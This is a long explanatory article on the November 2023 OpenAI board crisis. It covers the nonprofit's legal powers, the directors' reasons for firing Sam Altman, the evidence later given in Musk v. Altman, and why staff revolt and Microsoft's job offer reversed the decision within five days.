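# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis as a test of mission-driven AI governance

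## What power did OpenAI's board have, and how did it use it in November 2023?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A charity controlled it, and on 17 November 2023 the charity's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

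OpenAI was a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. It was also a prominent experiment in mission-driven governance, in which the people with final control of a company have a duty to a stated public purpose and not to investors. The firing is the best-known case of such a board using its strongest legal power against the head of a leading AI company.

### A charity in charge of a business

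OpenAI began in December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation (here "the nonprofit"). Its founding papers are public because it attached them to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it had to file as a charity with California's attorney general. Under its certificate of incorporation, the nonprofit existed to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit, and it could not operate for anyone's private gain. If it dissolved, any assets left after paying its debts had to go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose. It had no stock, so nobody could buy control of it.

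That certificate does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans. The term entered the legal purpose later. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which protests OpenAI's later plans to restructure, quotes the newer wording: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". People at OpenAI call this "the mission". The letter points out that building AGI is not itself the mission. A director could therefore conclude in good conscience that the mission called for a slower product launch or a different chief executive.

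OpenAI's leaders created the business arm in 2019, when they decided they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. OpenAI (2019) called the new entity a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated a maximum return in advance, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Investors and employees also signed papers accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake.

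By 2023 the structure had more layers but the same order of priorities. People held stakes in the business through several entities, one of which was Aestas, LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), which set out Aestas's terms as of April 2023, opens with a notice that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so. Holders needed the company's consent to transfer their interests.

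The Fletcher School at Tufts University puts the investment by Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, at $1 billion initially and more than $13 billion by 2024, without a seat on the nonprofit's board. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* observed that a backer of that size would normally ask for a seat and get one. Fortune (2023) reviewed a chart of the corporate structure and found that the nonprofit held full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees, Microsoft and venture capital firms.

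It is less clear how completely the structure separated money from control. Fortune wrote that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. Under the 2019 rules, however, a minority of directors could hold stakes, though only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In the statement announcing the firing, OpenAI (2023) claimed only that most of the board was independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

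### What the directors owed, and what a majority could do

In 2026, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. He told the jury that directors of a nonprofit owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. This means they must inform themselves, put the organisation ahead of their own interests, and keep it to its purpose. Because a nonprofit has no owners, its directors do not have to serve anyone's interest in profit. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer said that the board oversees the staff but does not manage the organisation itself, that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among its most important tasks, and that dismissal is appropriate if directors conclude that the chief executive is not advancing the mission.

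Schizer testified for Elon Musk, who brought the case, and was paid $1,500 an hour. His criticisms of OpenAI rested on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume. His general account of directors' duties is better supported. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it. In the reported cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer challenged Schizer's knowledge of AI and valuation, but not his description of directors' duties.

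The bylaws that OpenAI filed in 2017 gave the directors the means to act on these duties. Some charities have a wider membership that elects the board, but OpenAI's only members were its sitting directors, so they elected one another. They alone could set the size of the board, amend the bylaws, and remove a director with or without cause.

A majority of the directors could also remove a colleague who did not know that a vote was under way. A special board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, but the directors, acting as members, could skip the meeting if enough of them to carry a full vote signed a written consent. The bylaws required no prior notice of that consent. The board held all corporate powers, including power over the chief executive. Once a majority had removed the dissenting directors, it was the whole board and could use those powers without having to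 notify or outvote anyone else.

The 2017 text had probably changed by 2023. It allowed at most seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the members had evidently amended at least that provision. However, press accounts from the week of the crisis describe the same power of removal. *Non-profit motives*, a November 2023 article in The Economist, reported that a majority could add or remove directors, that the board decided if and when OpenAI had attained AGI, and that it was answerable only to itself. The last claim is slightly too strong, since state attorneys general supervise charities, but no investor, employee or customer had a vote.

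### From nine directors to six

Nine people sat on the board at the start of 2023. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, both venture capitalists, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Nobody took their places. The six who remained were:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI and chair of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
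- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner acted against Altman, and on a board of six, four votes were just enough for a majority. If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had stayed, the board would have had nine members and the four would have needed at least one more vote. The three outsiders, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, could not have formed a majority without a vote from inside the company. That vote came from Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI with Altman and Brockman.

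### The five days

The board publicly explained Altman's firing in one sentence: after a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. The statement gave no example. Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know about the meeting to fire Altman beforehand, according to a post of his that Fortune (2023) cited. An investor told the magazine that OpenAI's backers had heard nothing either.

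| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | The board announces that Altman will leave as chief executive and as a director. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Brockman loses the chair but is to keep his job; he resigns within hours. |
| 18 November | The directors discuss bringing Altman back. |
| 19 November | Altman and Brockman negotiate at OpenAI's offices. The board instead replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. |
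| 20 November | Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threaten to leave, and Microsoft offers Altman a post. |
| 21–22 November | The two sides agree that Altman will return as chief executive under an initial board of three: Bret Taylor as chair, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. |
| March 2024 | Altman rejoins the board after an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale. |

Murati was interim CEO for two days and Shear for two more, according to the dates in *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Of the four directors who had acted, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary, joined him on the new board.

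Altman returned as chief executive under the November agreement, but neither he nor Brockman returned to the board. For almost four months, Altman ran the company under directors who formally had the power to dismiss him again. When he regained his seat in March 2024, three new directors also joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

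### Why people treat it as a test

OpenAI had designed the structure for situations in which its mission and commercial interests might conflict. The Economist described it as a way to resist investors who might prefer a quick profit to safe AGI. Altman had cited the board's power as a reason to trust the company. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023, five months before it did so. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes that remark alongside a reply from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

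Ord's reply needs correcting because the directors could and did fire Altman, but they could not keep him fired. They had the formal power to remove him, meaning the legal right to decide, but not the practical power to make the decision last when staff, investors and suppliers objected. OpenAI's backers had almost no formal power but a good deal of practical power, because they supplied the capital and, in Microsoft's case, the computing that OpenAI's products ran on, as Fortune noted while the outcome was still open.

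The episode tested only the board's power over the chief executive. It does not directly settle whether the board could have stopped a particular model or turned down a particular deal. Whether the mission and commercial interest really conflicted that week also depends on why the directors acted, and they said very little about that at the time. The formal power has outlasted the 2023 structure. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the right to appoint and replace the directors of the company that succeeded the capped-profit business in October 2025.

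### The sources, and *Musk v. Altman*

The statements from November 2023 are the closest to the events but the least informative, because both sides were negotiating when they wrote them. The former directors gave fuller accounts in 2024, once they had left the board and could speak for themselves, including a detailed public explanation by Toner in May. These accounts are first-hand, but the directors were defending a decision that had cost them their seats.

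Toner and McCauley later testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit's work into a business, and that Microsoft had helped them. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Jurors heard Toner's testimony on 6 May, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), and parts of McCauley's video deposition the next day.

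Witnesses gave this evidence under oath and faced possible cross-examination, so it carries more weight than a press statement or an interview, but it is selective. Musk's lawyers used the firing to argue that Altman and Brockman were dishonest and had stopped serving the charity, and they chose their questions accordingly. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also excluded most evidence about AI safety, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The trial is therefore a better source on what the directors knew and were told than on whether OpenAI's technology was dangerous.

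Musk lost on 18 May 2026. After deliberating for less than two hours, a jury of nine unanimously found that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted its findings as the court's own, as Gold and Delouya reported for CNN, and dismissed the claims the same day under the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. Fortune (2026) gave that deadline as three years.

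The jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with the directors, or whether the directors were right to remove him. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows that they answered only the questions about timing. The American Bazaar lists the cut-off dates for the three counts, the latest of which is 5 August 2022, fifteen months before the board acted.

Both sides nonetheless drew larger conclusions. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the Daily Journal that the jury had found Musk's account to be "stories, not facts", which goes further than the verdict form. Musk said, correctly, that the court had never ruled on the merits. He also said that Altman and Brockman had beyond question stolen a charity, which the court did not find. He announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

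## Why did the board fire Altman?

When the directors fired Altman in November 2023, the only reason they gave was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and they have kept to that reason since. In 2024, and later under oath, they added examples, most of which concern what Altman told the board or failed to tell it. The evidence ranges from first-hand testimony to a story that had passed through two people before it reached the directors.

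### A pattern with no single cause

Toner gave her first long account on The TED AI Show, a podcast, in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had obstructed the board for years by "withholding information", misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes "outright lying". She said that he always had an innocent explanation for any one incident, but that eventually the four directors who fired him could no longer believe what he told them.

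She repeated this under oath, testifying that "a phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior', so no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives her fuller list: Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and complaints about his management from two members of his inner team. In a similar deposition, reported by The Mendocino Voice, McCauley described three "buckets of concerns" (resistance to oversight, lies, and alarm among senior leaders) and "repeated crisis events" that she traced to Altman's behaviour.

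Outsiders find a case like this hard to judge because each incident looks small or open to dispute. On the podcast, Toner gave three examples besides a dispute over her own board seat.

The first was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said on the podcast that the board learned of it on Twitter. In her deposition she said she first heard when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew. The two versions differ slightly, but in both, Altman had not told the board beforehand. Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. However, Taylor and Summers did not dispute the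 point when they answered Toner in The Economist in 2024. They replied that ChatGPT was a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That reasonably explains why a chief executive might not have thought the launch worth reporting. The example is weak evidence of dishonesty unless the board had told Altman to report launches in advance, and Toner mentioned no such instruction.

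Her second example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Toner said Altman never told the board that he owned it, though he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said in February 2024 that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to set it up, that the arrangement was always temporary, and that he had no personal investment in it. That explanation does not address whether he told the directors. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman confirmed at the trial that he holds a separate, indirect interest in OpenAI through the startup incubator Y Combinator.

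Toner's third example matters most for a board with a public mission. She said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information several times about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, which left them unable to judge how well those processes worked. She gave no details on the podcast.

### The dispute over Toner's seat

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of Anthropic, a rival frontier lab founded by former OpenAI employees. Altman was angry about it. According to Toner, he then "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. Press accounts from late 2023, which relied on unnamed sources, said Altman had led at least one director to believe that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, when she did not. Altman said in May 2024 that he disagreed very significantly with Toner's recollection of events.

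The allegation of dishonesty is about what Altman told directors about each other's opinions. It was not dishonest of him to object to the paper or to want Toner gone, and Sutskever had doubts about the paper too. In his October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever called the article a strange thing for her to have done and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed asking her to leave with Altman and had at one point supported the idea.

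That could have mattered because of the voting rules. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had all favoured removing Toner, they would have been one vote short of a majority, and a director who thought McCauley already agreed would have believed there were enough votes to remove Toner. Replacing Toner with an ally of Altman would also have left his critics without a majority. But the dispute cannot have first turned the directors against him, since by Toner's own account they were already talking seriously about firing him.

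### Sutskever's memo

Toner testified that the process began in part when Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after directors left in 2023.

After Sutskever talked with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, at least one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to those three directors, as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he believed that if Altman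 learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that Sutskever's memos ran to about 70 pages. The difference may be a similar memo he wrote about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not received when they questioned Sutskever. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a position on which humanity's future depended.

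Much of the long memo depended on Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that most or perhaps all of the screenshots came from her. She was also his source for a claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She had heard it from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not check it with him. He also did not ask Brockman about Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman. In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to certain employees, but he did not know whether they had, and he could not recall discussing it with the directors. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo himself, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He added that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

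Some of the complaints did come from his own experience. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Others had little to do with honesty. One passage faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting a demand by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

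Sutskever stood by the memo's main charge at the trial, although he had backed Altman's return in 2023. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he also testified that Altman's behavior would not help OpenAI reach any ambitious goal, including safe AGI. His interests conflict, since he founded a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, but also holds a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion.

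### Murati and the safety review

OpenAI's deployment safety board reviewed new models before release. In one section of the memo, Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about submitting GPT-4 Turbo for this review. Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and in 2025 he still did not know whether the model had been reviewed. He also admitted that he had never really known whether Altman supported or opposed a review.

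In a video deposition that the jury saw in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, a brief second-hand account, adds that she checked with Kwon, was told something different, and made sure the model went through the review anyway.

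Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, a harsher version in which Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. If Murati did send the model for review, Molo's claim that there was no review is wrong, but the alleged false statement remains. Altman made that statement to Murati, not to the directors, so it supports their view of his honesty but does not show that he misled them about this model.

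Murati's evidence is also awkward for the directors. She testified that Altman was "not always" candid with her and that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, but she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive. On the podcast, Toner said that two executives had told the board that Altman was not the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI, spoken of "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots. She did not name them, but Sutskever's account of the screenshots suggests that they were Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever also testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". Murati may have distrusted Altman and still thought that firing him would be a mistake. What she told the directors that autumn remains in dispute.

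### Altman's answer

Altman denied the central charge under oath on 12 May 2026, saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco, *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*). He spoke of "misunderstandings", criticised how the directors had handled his removal, and said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations.

When Molo asked Altman whether he always told the truth, Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, as Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reported. He also doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason for his dismissal, and pointed out that the board had asked him the next morning to come back.

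These answers are mostly general, and the directors are partly responsible for that. They did not raise their concerns with Altman before firing him, so there is no record from the time of how he would have answered each one. Toner said they kept silent because he would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had suspected they were going to fire him.

### The WilmerHale review

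After joining the board, Taylor and Summers formed a special committee to examine the firing. On 8 December 2023 the committee hired WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The published findings come from a summary OpenAI released in March 2024.

Some of WilmerHale's findings favour the former directors. The firm found that they had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons. This counts against Altman's suspicion that they had some other motive. Taylor told reporters that the review also found that the board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster comes to a close* (2024).

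The review was more critical of the process. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever later agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Toner said the directors had discussed the decision intensively for several weeks. These accounts are compatible, because the directors could have spent those weeks discussing evidence they had done little to check.

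WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", meaning the board was free to fire him but did not have to. That conclusion does not settle whether firing him was wise or whether he had misled anyone. The new board went further, saying it had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. Its members included D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman four months earlier.

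OpenAI never released a written report. OODA Loop wrote that WilmerHale's lawyers had submitted one, but OpenAI's summary mentions only that they briefed the special committee several times. The public therefore cannot tell which of the alleged incidents the lawyers confirmed, rejected or left unresolved.

Taylor and Summers relied on the review in their Economist reply to an article by Toner and McCauley on whether AI companies can govern themselves. They rejected the former directors' claims about events at OpenAI and said that both had contributed amply to the review. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Their experience is relevant to whether he should have stayed on in 2024, but it is weaker evidence about the years before, because a chief executive who has just been fired for a lack of candour has good reason to be open with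 the next board.

### Was it about safety?

According to OpenAI's summary, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. Taylor and Summers wrote more broadly that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. This is a judgement on whether the removal was justified, whereas the summary describes the directors' motives.

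The former directors do not contradict the summary. Toner has denied that a technical advance frightened the board, and neither she nor McCauley has named a model that they fired Altman to stop. They complain mainly about what he told the board, which is not among the causes the summary excludes. The directors could have stopped believing Altman, including about safety, even if no product prompted the firing.

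The directors had few ways besides Altman to find out what was happening at OpenAI. Toner called the chief executive the board's "main conduit to the company", and at the trial Molo pressed Altman on why the nonprofit had no full-time employees until shortly before the lawsuit. McCauley testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and that she had come to doubt the board's oversight just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". The directors fired Altman to try to enforce honest reporting, not to block a release. They would have needed honest reports to judge whether any model was dangerous.

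## Why was the decision reversed within five days?

The directors needed four votes to fire Altman. To keep him out, they also needed OpenAI's staff to stay and Microsoft to accept a new chief executive. By Monday 20 November, most of the staff were threatening to leave, Microsoft had offered to hire them, and Sutskever had changed sides.

When the directors gave way, they still held every formal power they had used on the Friday. Altman and Brockman were off the board, and of the four remaining directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could have outvoted Sutskever.

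### The staff letter

*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) puts the number at 700 out of 770, so by either count at least nine in ten employees signed.

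In their letter, employees criticized the process by which the board had removed Altman, which they said had "undermined our mission and company". They could hardly answer the charges against him, because they had not seen the evidence. The letter is therefore good evidence that employees wanted Altman back, but it does little to establish whether he had been honest with the board.

Employees also had money at stake. Skeet (2023), in *OpenAI's board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, pointed out that Altman had been close to completing a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees could sell their shares to investors. Press reports at the time put the company's valuation in that sale at about $86 billion. Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, suggested that the staff might be more interested in profit than the board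 was. That is possible, but employees who were loyal to Altman or feared for the mission would also have signed the letter.

Altman had some part in the revolt. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice. Altman also texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. This evidence does not show that anyone signed the letter against their own judgement.

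A hypothetical employee's choice helps explain why so many people signed. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and hopes to sell $1 million of shares in the tender offer (both figures are invented). She expects the sale to collapse if Altman stays out, whether or not she signs. Signing therefore does not put her shares at risk, though she may lose her job if she has to carry out her threat to resign.

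Suppose an employee stands to gain $1 million if Altman returns, and she thinks her signature makes his return one percentage point more likely. Signing is then worth $10,000 to her. If she has to leave with no other job to go to, she might spend six months out of work and lose $150,000 in pay. With an even chance of having to leave, her expected loss is $75,000, far more than she stands to gain by signing. But if Microsoft has promised her a job at the same pay, the expected loss falls to about zero, and signing makes financial sense even if her signature has only a tiny effect.

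Employees risked little by threatening to leave, so the threat does not show how many would have left. The directors could not find out without risking the company. The timing fits this account, though not perfectly. The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* lists a report of Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI employees at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on 20 November, and a report of the staff's threat at 6:49 a.m. However, Altman and Murati were already discussing a letter in texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning, so Microsoft's offer may have increased the number of signatures without prompting the letter.

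### Microsoft's offer and its views on the new board

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that he had not known Altman's firing was coming. He thought a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Nadella said he had tried to hire Altman and Brockman partly to keep them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

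Microsoft could put pressure on the board by offering jobs to OpenAI's people, so it did not have to threaten to withdraw its money or computing power. As Skeet noted, it made the offer while still planning to work with OpenAI, which protected it whichever side won. Fortune (2023) concluded that the blanket job guarantee had "forced the board's hand". The directors could have refused a demand from Microsoft, which had no vote, but they could not stop it from hiring their staff.

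Microsoft's executives also discussed who should replace the directors. At the trial, Musk's lawyers introduced a text thread from 21 November in which Altman asked Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its technology chief Kevin Scott about candidates. GeekWire published many of the names from a newly unredacted version. Scott's response to the suggestion of Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, was a "strong, strong no". Nadella admitted in court that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

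Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The outcome partly supports both arguments. Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Smith called Summers "too risky a proposition", but Summers got the seat. Of the candidates Microsoft's executives suggested, GeekWire identifies one who later joined the board, Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested. Altman evidently consulted Microsoft closely, but the thread does not show that it had a veto.

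### How the directors lost Murati and Sutskever

The directors had kept their plans secret because they feared Altman would undermine them, so they could not prepare the people they would need the next day. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the firing (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

Murati mattered most because she was the interim chief executive, the staff knew her, and her complaints had supplied much of the case against Altman. According to Toner, Murati did not want the interim post unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not understand that she was best placed to do that. Toner testified that Murati had waited to see how the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also called her "remarkably passive" and said she had seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations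 with the directors had contributed to the firing.

Murati gave a different account. She testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared "the company completely blowing up", as Khaleej Times reported. Her texts show that she was working to bring Altman back while she was still the board's choice to replace him. She told him she hoped Nadella could "help undo this", and confirmed that D'Angelo knew she had rehired Altman. Her signature came first on the staff letter.

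The directors explained their decision to Murati, who told Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. They gave the staff and Microsoft much less. On the Sunday, they said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but Field quotes no example from it. Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this". Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation. Even Shear, whom the board had just appointed, promised to hire an independent investigator to examine what had led to the firing, according to Fortune (2023).

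The directors may have stayed silent because a detailed public explanation could have exposed Murati as a source. If so, they needed her permission or support before they acted, and they did not have her support.

Sutskever said at the trial that if he had not reversed course, "the company would be destroyed", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. He had avoided the internet over the weekend and did not know at first about the staff revolt or Microsoft's plans. In his deposition, he denied worrying about losing his shares. On Monday morning, Murati told Scott that the board was close to resigning and cited Sutskever's signature on the letter as a sign of this.

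### Did OpenAI have to survive?

Over that weekend, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership under the proposal, and that he did not know which side approached the other first. He remembered a call on which Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, both co-founders of Anthropic, were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. He said the talks ended very soon afterwards. He had been very unhappy about the proposal and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

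Toner disputes this. After the deposition became public, she wrote that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and that she disagreed with his memory of the other directors' views, as Marketing AI Institute reported. They agree that the call took place but disagree about who supported a merger. A day or two after the firing, the directors considered handing the company to a competitor, which suggests that they had no settled plan for who would run it.

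Sutskever also described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner answering "something to the effect of that it is consistent", though he thought she had put it more directly. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but for him the answer at the time was "definitely 'No'".

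The remark is defensible as a statement about the directors' duties. The nonprofit's purpose was to benefit humanity, and a director could believe that a dangerous or badly governed OpenAI was worse than none. According to Fortune (2023), an OpenAI lawyer told Toner that the company might collapse and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. Under that argument, the directors' first duty was to keep the business alive, but OpenAI's founding papers do not put that duty first. Still, the remark could only have hurt the directors' chances of keeping the staff, because people who were worried about losing the company heard that a director could accept that loss, and she had not shown them what would justify it.

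### What the directors got in return

Altman's conditions for returning included the removal of the old board and a new one vetted with Nadella's approval, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. The directors did not concede everything. They secured:

- **Altman's absence from the board.** He and Brockman came back to the company without their seats.
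- **A seat for D'Angelo.** One of the four who had fired Altman could take part in choosing the next directors.
- **Two new directors from outside the company.** Altman told Microsoft's executives that the arrangement was "bullshit" but that he wanted to save OpenAI, so he evidently saw it as a concession.
- **An inquiry.** Press accounts from that week said that Altman had agreed to an investigation, which became the WilmerHale review.
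- **The existing legal structure.** The new directors kept "the same unchecked powers", as *Non-profit motives* noted.

The last item could have been the most valuable, depending on who held the powers. The Economist expected the new directors to be more attuned to investors' interests. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried that they lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the candidates he had suggested came from a safety background. Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

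### Structure or execution?

One explanation is that no board in this position could have won. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, argued in the Harvard Business Review in December 2023 that investors with no say in OpenAI could still hire its chief executive and staff. He compared hiring Altman to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, according to Matteo Gatti's review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Employees of a company bound to a mission can take their knowledge to one with no such limits. Tallarita also thought that stricter rules against pursuing profit would make it harder to raise capital. He concluded that corporate governance cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", as quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

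*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published by the Harvard Law Review, likewise attributes Altman's return to a powerful "investor-supplier" and an "irreplaceable labor force".

The other explanation is that these particular directors handled the firing badly. Nadella called it "amateur city". Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience, and the letter Murati signed also criticised the process. Nadella and Murati had reason to blame the directors, since both had worked to bring Altman back and Microsoft was a defendant when Nadella testified. Sutskever's evidence is harder to dismiss because he was criticising a decision he had taken part in.

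If the problem was structural, a board that had a successor in place, had checked its evidence and had explained itself fully in public would still have lost once Microsoft offered to hire everyone, whereas if the problem was execution, such a board would have kept enough of the staff to survive. The mass letter, the job offer and Murati's defection fit both explanations, because a badly explained decision and another job readily available would each have encouraged people to leave.

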